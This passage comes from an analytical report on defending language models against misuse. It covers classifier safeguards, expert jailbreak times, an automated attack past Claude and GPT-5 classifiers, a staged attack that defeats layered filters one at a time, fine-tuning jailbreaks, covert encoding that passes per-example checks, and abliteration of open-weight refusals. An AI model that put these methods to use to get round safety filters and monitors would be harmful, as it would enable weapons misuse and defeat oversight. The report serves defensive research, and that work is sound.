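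Majumdar and Chavan propose that developers keep a growing collection of known attacks and test every update against all of it, to catch updates that undo earlier repairs. They built a small demonstration using garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. Their check also includes harmless prompts that the filter must let through, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise pass. Such a filter would also satisfy the theorem. The collection can reveal when a known attack works again, but not whether attacks that nobody has recorded would work.

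New features add attacks to the list. A longer context window, which lets a model read more text at once, makes room for attacks that supply many examples of harmful answers. An agent with a new tool may act on an instruction that was harmless when the model could only reply in words. Majumdar and Chavan show that, under suitable conditions, the developer will still eventually repair each particular attack. But the attacks may never all be closed at the same time. If every round adds ten attacks and testers have a 5% chance of finding each open one, the number open settles at around 200. Each stays open for about 20 rounds on average, so an attacker, who needs only one, has plenty of time.

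### Fewer compromises or shorter ones

A developer that can't close every attack still has to choose between finding weaknesses sooner and responding faster after someone exploits one. Majumdar and Chavan model this as another game in which the defender moves first. The developer chooses m, the rate at which it finds weaknesses before attackers do, and μ, the rate at which it repairs those that attackers have already exploited. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. At the attacker's best level of effort, the results are:

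chance of compromise = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

expected time compromised = chance of compromise/μ

Here θ is higher when an attack is more valuable or searching takes fewer resources. Once m × μ reaches θ, the attacker gives up because searching is no longer worthwhile. Faster repair therefore discourages attacks as well as shortening them, because a weakness that will soon be fixed is worth less effort.

The researchers calculated the developer's best choices for several invented sets of costs:

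| What the developer pays for | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Finding weaknesses | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Faster repair | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.20 |

(The average includes cases with no compromise. The rows use different costs, so they don't show which choice is better value.)

When the developer pays for both hardening and repair but doesn't stop attacks completely, cheaper repair shortens each compromise but doesn't change the chance of one. In one comparison, a developer that could pay for faster repair had the same 58% chance of compromise as one that couldn't, but it spent an average of 0.25 units of time compromised instead of 0.58.

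These results assume that harm builds up for as long as a weakness stays open. That assumption fits a scam campaign or an intruder reading an agent's mailbox. It also partly fits the novice in Anthropic's plans, who needs prolonged help and would have to find a new jailbreak each time the developer closed the last one. It doesn't fit someone who needs only one missing step, because they can save the answer before the weakness is fixed.

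## Filters and fine-tuning interfaces of hosted models

The time an attacker needs to find a new jailbreak depends on the provider's defences. A provider that hosts a model can put defences between the customer and the parameters, where the customer can't switch them off.

The most basic defence is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. Skilled testers routinely get past it, so some providers add classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules on what the model may and may not help with, and generated artificial training examples from it. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it. They complement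 each other because an attacker trying to get an answer past the output classifier often has to put something odd in the request, which the input classifier may catch.

The output classifier in that version judged each answer on its own, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked innocent without the question, such as a list of temperatures and times. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

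Providers also watch accounts and can ban customers who keep triggering the filters. They can block attacks that start to circulate online and pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. These measures are slower than a classifier, but watching an account can catch a customer whose requests look harmless individually.

### Why the strongest filters cover only a few harms

Classifiers take a lot of computation to run because they have to check every exchange, even though nearly all are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues cut the computation to a fortieth of what their baseline classifier needed, partly by having lightweight classifiers screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more computation. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers that work on the numbers the main model computes while it processes text.

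Filters also refuse some harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, that would be 50,000 refusals. If one exchange in a million were an attempt to get weapons advice, there would be 100 such attempts, so at least 49,900 of the refusals would be mistakes. Ten filters with the same refusal rate, each for a different harm, could refuse up to 500,000 exchanges a day.

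AISI points out that a type of misuse is easier to defend against when few legitimate requests resemble it. Few people have a good reason to ask for a detailed weapons protocol, but a person who asks how to exploit a software flaw is often the one who has to fix it. AISI also found that safeguards were uneven even within a single type of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

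### How long experts take to break in

AISI's testers pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a strong universal jailbreak. To count, it has to get forbidden information out of the model about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would give it. AISI's trends report and *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by its researcher Xander Davies, give these times:

| Comparison | Less protected | More protected |
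|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harms against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The team broke every system it tested, including the ones in the right-hand column.

The second row shows how narrow the protection can be. The same text box on the same model was about 30 times harder to break for biology than for other harms. The biology classifiers still check requests that use the ten-minute jailbreak, so it doesn't weaken the defence against biological weapons. But victims of fraud or harassment have no protection beyond the ten minutes it takes to jailbreak the model.

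AISI attributes these differences to the effort companies put into their defences. It compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that a weaker classifier cannot.

Expert time is, as Davies says, "a pretty rough metric". The first model in the table was broken with an attack that was already public, so the 40-fold gap between it and the second reflects what outsiders had published as well as how good the safeguards were. But Davies also says that his team's attacks become more sophisticated whenever the defences improve, so seven hours of work by a more practised team may represent more than 40 times the difficulty. AISI also warns that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show whether the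 answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

### An automated attack on the best-defended models

AISI's figures cover models released up to October 2025. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported an almost fully automated attack. The only feedback it needs from each query is whether the classifier blocked it. The team, mostly from AISI, aimed the attack at the biology classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier protecting OpenAI's GPT-5.

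| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries needed to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the models gave when answering biological misuse questions that the team had not used to develop the attack. With basic follow-up prompting, the average for Claude rose to 68% and the best score to 80.4%. The Claude averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so they overstate what a typical attempt achieves. The team used different questions for the two companies, so the columns don't show whose classifier is better.

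The $330 price is misleading because it leaves out much of what the attack required. The team spent months developing it, using a human-discovered jailbreak to get past the main model's own refusals and accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If half of the 660,000 queries triggered a flag, and the provider banned each account at its hundredth flag, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. Davies and colleagues conclude that providers should look for patterns across many queries, because improving the classifier's judgement of single exchanges probably won't stop this kind of attack.

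The result also reduces how much reassurance we can take from human testing. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers went through about 3,700 hours of attacks by outside participants, who found one fully universal jailbreak. For the later version, Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of testing in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Yet *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) found that the automated attack got 92% to 100% of jailbroken queries past the latest classifier on three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. The sample was only 25 harmful biology prompts, so 92% means 23 of them. But an attack that got even half of them past the classifier would be a serious problem, and thousands of hours of human testing had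 revealed little sign of one.

### Taking a set of layers apart

Anthropic and OpenAI use several layers of defence at once, and by the product rule, a few decent layers together should be very hard to get through. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a pipeline built from openly available models. An input classifier checked each request, the language model Qwen3-14B answered it, and an output classifier checked the answer. The researchers set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is more than customers of a real product would accept, so the test favoured the defence.

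The researchers first tried three ordinary attacks that automatically reword or disguise a request without accounting for the classifiers. All three failed every time on a set of especially dangerous requests with no innocent use. The researchers then tried a staged attack, which finds a way past each component in turn and combines the results.

| Attack | Success on the most dangerous requests |
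|---|---|
| Three ordinary attacks | 0% |
| Staged attack developed on the pipeline itself | 71% |
| Staged attack developed on a different pipeline | 33% |

The 71% success rate comes from the best of four versions, and all the versions the team tried took a total of 507 hours of computing on a high-end chip. The pipeline still gave some protection, because one of the ordinary attacks succeeded more than 71% of the time against the same model without classifiers.

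For the last row, the researchers developed the attack in only 15 chip-hours on a stand-in pipeline they fully controlled, then used it on the real target. The 33% probably overstates what an outsider could achieve, because the researchers chose the most promising candidates by testing them on the target's separate components, which an outsider usually can't do. They also say this version would not work against a classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. The first staged attack is more worrying for commercial systems, since McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by going through their components one at a time.

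The layers added to an attacker's work instead of multiplying it as expected, because the pipeline's responses revealed which component had blocked a request, so an attacker could defeat the components one at a time. A combination lock has the same weakness if each dial clicks at the right position. Three dials of 100 positions each have a million combinations, but a thief who hears the clicks needs at most 300 tries. When the researchers tested Claude Opus 4, its interface explicitly identified the blocking component, and they could infer it for GPT-5.

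Once the attacker has a way past each component, the same tricks work on most requests. If each of three tricks worked 90% of the time, independently, the combination would work 73% of the time. The product rule still holds, but the analyst has to use the pass rates of an attacker who has prepared for each layer, which may be close to one. Pass rates measured with ordinary attacks are a poor guide to those rates. Although the 0% in the first row was measured correctly, it would have been a very poor estimate of the risk from a capable attacker.

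McKenzie and colleagues suggest making all refusals look alike and running every request through every stage, so that neither the wording nor the response time shows which stage blocked a request. An attacker could still practise on a similar pipeline, so they also advise companies not to release their classifiers or closely related models, and to train classifiers on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

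### From expert hours to real attackers

Most of the people a provider worries about lack the expertise of AISI's testers. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak, which is surely right, but it doesn't estimate how much longer. A provider can't work this out by multiplying the expert time by some factor, because a few novices may stumble on a jailbreak in an evening and many would never succeed however long they tried.

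Expert hours also don't measure the risk of getting caught, including how many accounts a real attacker would have lost along the way. This risk matters much more for the automated attack, with its hundreds of thousands of queries, than for an attack that needs few. The staged attack that McKenzie and colleagues developed elsewhere needed only about 40 tries per request on the target, which would give account monitoring little evidence to work with. Two attacks that take an expert the same seven hours can therefore pose very different risks.

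Copying a published jailbreak can take minutes, so once one is public, the model's protection depends on how quickly the provider fixes it. Suppose a new jailbreak appears every 60 days and each fix takes six days. A working jailbreak is then available a tenth of the time. Someone who tries on a random day will usually fail, but someone who keeps checking for two months will find one. Halving the repair time would reduce exposure as much as halving the frequency of new jailbreaks.

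Davies and colleagues withheld important details of their automated attack, and experienced engineers who tried to rebuild it from the public paper still had substantial research to do. That should keep novices from using it for a while. But the attack exploits a general weakness of classifiers, so a provider can't fix it with a single patch. If someone published a finished tool, its users could produce a new jailbreak after each repair for a few hundred dollars, as long as they could keep enough accounts open. The provider would then depend less on fast repairs and more on spotting and banning those accounts.

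### Fine-tuning as a way round the filters

Businesses use fine-tuning interfaces to teach a private copy of a model their house style or a specialised task. If an attacker uses one to train away the copy's refusals, hardening the original model against jailbreaks no longer helps much.

Jailbreak-tuning means training a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak and then using that jailbreak on it. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this method on the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted the Claude model, screened the training data for harmful content, but Google's Vertex AI service did not.

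The researchers scored answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully willing and specific). The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more. Several strong prompt-only jailbreaks stayed below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The team also checked four OpenAI models for lost capability, and three did about as well on a general knowledge test after the attack as before. In several cases, newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

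Jobs on hosted models cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours, most of it waiting. For GPT-4.1, the researchers needed ten minutes of engineering time. That looks like far less effort than seven hours of expert work, but the comparison is loose because the models, requests and scoring all differed. The scoring also gives higher marks to direct, detailed answers without checking whether they are correct, a gap that matters for weapons. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is still an open question how capable these altered models are of causing real harm.

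### Why checking each example is not enough

Providers can check the uploaded examples and reject any that look harmful. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking examples one at a time can't be enough, even with a very good checker.

The argument assumes that providers allow some requests containing harmful text when the task itself is innocent, such as classifying a message as dangerous. It also assumes that models vary their wording in harmless ways, which they do. An attacker can then give these variations a private meaning. Each training example and each answer from the finished model is innocent when read alone, so a checker that looks at them one at a time can't detect the harmful information, which is in a pattern across them.

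The researchers showed that this works on OpenAI's interface, where it also got past a stricter monitor of their own. However, they tested it only on multiple-choice questions about homemade explosives and copyright violation. Picking one of four options conveys so little information that a page of instructions would take over a thousand answers. The argument proves that checking examples one by one can't stop every attack, but it doesn't show that the remaining attacks could teach a novice a long procedure.

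Other work suggests that such checks also miss much simpler attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), researchers ran their collection of hostile training sets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels harmful text. The tool flagged nothing in most of the sets. In one set, 1% of the examples were hostile, and the tool flagged only examples from the other 99%. The paper proposes having AI agents audit fine-tuning jobs.

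Checking the finished model's answers has similar limits. In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues (2026), some of them at Anthropic, fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 so that its harmful answers passed Anthropic's text classifiers while it kept about 95% of its scores on reasoning tests. Probes, which read the model's internal activations, did much better. Given one harmful and one harmless example, they ranked the harmful one higher at least 97% of the time. An attacker can disguise the text, but the model still has to process its meaning, and that shows up in the activations. Sel and colleagues tried several ways of training a model to evade the probes and none worked, though they say that false alarms and stronger attacks need more study.

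### Stricter checks and closed interfaces

Providers have tightened their checks. In early 2025, according to Davies and colleagues, OpenAI rejected a training set if it had "too many" examples that broke its rules. By October, *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) described a policy of rejecting the whole job over one flagged example and, if the job went ahead, testing the finished model for safety. These checks blocked the researchers' early attempts. Rejecting a job over one flagged example should stop a careless attacker who mixes openly harmful examples into a large harmless set, but it does nothing about examples the checker doesn't flag.

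A provider can also close the interface, and OpenAI is doing so in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, according to OpenAI's schedule of retired models and features. On 2 July it extended this to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Copies that customers have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model, which is scheduled for 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An attacker who altered a copy before the restrictions could therefore keep using it until its base model is retired, unless OpenAI notices.

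The schedule gives no reason for closing the fine-tuning route to OpenAI's customers. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one customer guesses that the company may be trying to save money. Sel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that providers did not yet offer unrestricted fine-tuning of the most capable models, and warned that the danger would grow if they did.

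How much closing a model's fine-tuning interface reduces risk depends on which other models an attacker can fine-tune. Sel and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead open ones by months to more than a year, and note that running the largest open models takes equipment that users of a hosted service don't need. Closing the interface on a leading model therefore denies attackers both the extra capability and the convenience. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so open models will probably have caught up with it by 2027, and closing its interface would then deny attackers only the convenience.

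## Training a model to resist one kind of attack

The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict how people access it once they have downloaded it, so the developer has to build defences into the parameters. Several kinds of attack work on those same parameters. Training a model to resist one attack may make the others harder, easier or no different.

### Small changes to pictures

Researchers first encountered this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. They could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers then published many papers proposing ways to resist such changes, often citing security as the reason.

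Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that these defences rarely matched what a real attacker would do. An attacker needs an invisible change only if somebody would otherwise notice it. In one of their examples, a person illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the attack to succeed and will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, both of which pirates use. A classifier that resists invisible changes is little use to the broadcaster if a cropped picture still gets past it.

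A year later, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that making a model more resistant to one kind of change can make it less resistant to another. They used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. The attacks included changing every pixel a little, changing a few pixels a lot, and slightly rotating or shifting the picture.

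They first proved that the trade-off exists in a simple invented task. A classifier has to guess whether a label is +1 or −1 from one strong clue, which usually equals the label, and many weak ones. Each weak clue is a random number that leans very slightly towards the label, so the weak clues are useful only when many are combined.

Suppose the strong clue is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.02 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. One attacker may change every clue by up to 0.04. Another may change the clues by up to 2 in total and can apply all of that to a single clue. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

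| Classifier uses | No attack | Small change to every clue | Large change to one clue | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong clue | 5% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| The sum of the weak clues | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.05% |

The first attacker can't move the strong clue far enough to matter but can make all the weak ones favor the wrong answer. The second can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1 but barely affects the weak ones, whose sum averages 200. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% under the two attacks, which is the same error as always answering +1.

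The trade-off was milder on real pictures. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, models trained to resist several kinds of change usually had 5–10% additional error compared with models trained against a single kind. The worst case was a digit classifier trained against three kinds of pixel noise, which got only 52% of the pictures right under attack. It had looked stronger against attacks that follow gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, because training had partly hidden the gradients without removing the weakness. Tramèr and Boneh also showed that resisting each kind of change separately may not be enough against an attacker who combines them, for instance by adding pixel noise to a slightly rotated picture.

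Later researchers looked for better ways to train against several kinds of change. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) describes the original problem as overfitting to one kind of change, and conjectures that training has to cover every kind but needn't use them all at once. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) reported the best results of its time, though researchers were still trying to explain why such training is difficult. These methods train against changes researchers chose in advance, so the objection from Gilmer and colleagues applies to them too.

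### Two methods for resisting fine-tuning

Developers who train language models to resist attacks have mostly focused on fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is training meant to keep a model's safeguards in place when others alter its parameters. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests whether two tamper-resistance methods also help against attackers who don't fine-tune.

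In the first method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning at each stage of training and measures how much more likely the attacked model is to give harmful answers than to refuse. The developer then adjusts the original model so that it would still refuse after such an attack. A second part of the training is meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

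The second method, SEAM, trains the model so that changes that make it better at harmful tasks also make it worse at harmless ones. An attacker who fine-tunes it on harmful examples should end up with a model that does everything badly. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and pushes it away from harmful answers.

Kuo and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need to teach the model anything, because it has already learned a lot of harmful information from its original training data. Removing the refusals may be enough. They tried two well-known methods that take little effort and no fine-tuning. Abliteration finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the parameters to suppress it. Prefilling starts the model's answer with a few cooperative words, and the model continues from there.

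The team trained its own TAR and SEAM versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested with three standard collections of harmful requests. Another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Unhardened | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
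| | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Unhardened | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Unhardened | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

On BeaverTails, abliteration raised the success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. The unhardened model reached 85% after abliteration. Compared with that model, SEAM lowered the attack's success rate by about 14% and TAR lowered it by about 69%, although neither method targets abliteration. SEAM looked safer than TAR in the results without an attack.

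### How much TAR helped

On HarmBench, with no attack applied, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests, compared with 7% for the unhardened model. Training the model to resist fine-tuning seems to have made it refuse fewer harmful requests on this test, even without an attack.

The paper's figures for TAR also conflict on AdvBench and HarmBench, though they agree on BeaverTails. The researchers made 96 abliterated versions of each model and counted an attack as successful if any of them gave a harmful answer. In the main results, the full search succeeds 62% of the time on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench. A second table, which shows how success grows with the number of versions, gives 68% and 77% for what the paper describes as the same search. On HarmBench, 20 versions picked at random already reached 66%, and trying more versions can't lower that. TAR's protection on HarmBench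 was therefore probably much weaker than the 33% suggests.

Even the BeaverTails result may depend on how the answers are scored. In a later experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model, Kuo and colleagues used a different AI judge and a separate set of BeaverTails requests. Abliteration succeeded 99% of the time on the unhardened model, 98% on SEAM and 83% on TAR, so TAR lowered its success by only 16%. The paper doesn't explain why the two experiments' results differ.

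TAR also damaged the model. On a general knowledge test with four options per question, the unhardened model scored 68.0%, the SEAM model 63.0% and the TAR model 47.4%. After abliteration, the TAR model's answers to harmless instructions got even worse. Some of its apparent resistance may be a loss of ability, since a confused answer is less likely to count as harmful. Few developers would release a model that had lost about 20 points on general knowledge, though another team might manage to apply TAR with less damage.

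The results also varied between models. TAR helped only a little on a Gemma model with about a billion parameters, where abliteration still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 93% without hardening. On a small Qwen model, SEAM cut abliteration's success rate from 70% to 16%, a much larger drop than on the large Llama. But prefilling succeeded slightly more often against the SEAM version (34%) than against the unhardened Qwen (27%), and combining the two attacks brought the success rate back up to 63%.

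An attacker with some skill can try all 96 versions, but a novice is more likely to download one altered copy that somebody else published. When the researchers used other prompts to choose a single version in advance, it succeeded on 58% of the BeaverTails requests for SEAM and 6% for TAR. The 26% figure may therefore understate TAR's protection against that novice, at least on BeaverTails. On HarmBench, the single version still succeeded 40% of the time.

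### Repairing one route at a time

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which uses TAR's idea of rehearsing the attack during training. The developer abliterates the model and adjusts it so that the abliterated copy is less able to produce harmful answers. On the small Gemma model, ART lowered abliteration's success from 93% to 49% on its own, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. It also lowered prefilling's success, from 20% to 5% on its own. The unhardened model refused none of the harmless test requests, but with ART it refused 11%.

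The researchers then tested ART on the 8-billion-parameter Llama against both abliteration and fine-tuning. These results come from the experiment with the second judge. The table's last column shows the higher of the two success rates, which is what an attacker gets by choosing the better method for the whole set of requests.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Abliteration | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
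| Unhardened | 76.6% | 99% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% | 76.8% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% | 67% |

ART did nothing against fine-tuning. It cut abliteration's success rate by 34 percentage points, but an attacker who can also fine-tune would switch to fine-tuning and lose only about 22 points. This is the weakest-link limit described in the section on adding up risks. Adding ART to TAR lowered the success rates of both attacks, but the attacker still succeeded two times in three.

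SEAM hardly reduced the success of fine-tuning either, although it was designed to resist fine-tuning. The attack mixed a small share of harmful examples into mostly harmless data, which may have avoided the backfire that SEAM relies on. A defence can therefore work against only some forms of the attack it targets.

Developers can't rely on newer models to resist having their refusals removed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases of open models and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

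### Leaving knowledge out of the model

TAR and SEAM mainly protect a model's refusals and leave most of the harmful knowledge in its parameters. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out from the start by filtering the pretraining data, the text from which a language model learns most of what it can do. If the model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker who gets past its refusals won't get that knowledge from it.

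O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch to test filters on the pretraining data. The stricter filter removed about 8.4% of the documents, those containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the stricter filter would have removed. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

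The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

Filtering helped against several kinds of attack, including specially designed prompts and direct interference with the model's internal activity. Against these attacks, it performed about as well overall as circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles how a model processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

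The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) from relevant biology papers. Earlier defences added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps. UK AISI, which took part in the research, says that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against this kind of attack. However, the models were small and had limited abilities, and the tests covered factual knowledge, not whether anyone could use the models to make a weapon.

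Anthropic has tried a similar approach. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. For example, if an unfiltered model scored 30 points above chance, the filtered one would score about 20 points above it. The filtered model would be less helpful to an attacker but would keep most of the measured capability.

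Not every harm depends on knowledge that a developer can remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and find that filtering training data has worked best for whole areas of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on them. That would explain why two other teams found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack.

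### What it costs to put the knowledge back

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fine-tuning one of the filtered language models for 10,000 steps would cost an attacker who already has suitable data about $50 in computing.

Getting the data may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology collection they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. But once somebody has shared such a collection, other attackers would pay for little more than the computing.

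Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested filtering training data in a field where most of the data is public. They studied protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences much as other language models predict words. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

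Filtering reduced how much larger models improved on viral proteins, with almost no effect on other proteins. The researchers scored each model on how well its predictions about mutations matched the ranking found in laboratory experiments, with 1 being a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none.

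The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. Performance returned almost completely. They measured the computation needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting missing parts of viral proteins:

| Parameters | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

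(An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The costs in the first two rows use the price that Maiwald and colleagues applied to the largest model.) The cost rises with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models, but the study doesn't show how far the trend continues. The researchers trained only one model of each kind and tested only one attack, so a cheaper attack may exist. They also measured predictions about proteins, not anyone's ability to cause harm.

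UK AISI describes filtering in these models as effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Similar doubts apply to Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect complex organisms, including people, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could sometimes restore excluded knowledge quickly, and that filtered models may still contain useful signals that simple tools can pick up. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* makes the second point about Evo 2. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

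When Maiwald and colleagues left some families of viruses out of the training data, the model's predictions got worse mostly for those families. It seems to have needed data on a family to predict that family's proteins well. Restricting access to data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore keep filtering effective for longer, though it can't take back data that people already have.

The protection was incomplete even without that data. Fine-tuning on laboratory results for permitted, non-viral proteins closed 63% of the largest filtered model's original gap on viral mutations, though an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning remained clearly better. The language models, by contrast, recovered nothing from harmless fine-tuning, but they were trained on encyclopaedia articles, which are much less closely related to weapons biology than one protein is to another.

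### What the routes have in common

A measure can close several routes when it removes something they all need. Abliteration, prefilling and fine-tuning on a handful of examples stop a model refusing in different ways, but all three rely on harmful knowledge already in the parameters. Filtering removes that knowledge, so the developer doesn't have to predict which of the three an attacker will use. ART made abliteration and prefilling less successful, but on its own it left fine-tuning as successful as before, so the knowledge was presumably still in the parameters.

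In attack-tree terms, the attacker has to both stop the refusals and obtain the knowledge. Suppose stopping the refusals costs $10 by abliteration and $50 by fine-tuning. A defence that makes abliteration $1,000 more expensive raises the cost of the cheapest attack by only $40, because the attacker can fine-tune instead. If filtering forces the attacker to spend $1,000 to restore the missing knowledge, the cost of the cheapest attack rises from $10 to at least about $1,000. The two costs may not add up, because one fine-tuning run might both restore the knowledge and remove the refusals. For the protein models, the extra cost was under $80, which shows that a measure can cover many attack routes and still provide only weak protection.

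Developers can't always stop two attacks by removing something that both depend on. In the image classification task that Tramèr and Boneh invented, each attacker can change a different clue, and a classifier that stops relying on one clue becomes vulnerable to the attacker who can change the other. Fraud presents a similar problem for a different reason. The knowledge that lets a model write a persuasive business email also lets it write a persuasive scam, so a developer can't remove that knowledge without ruining the product.

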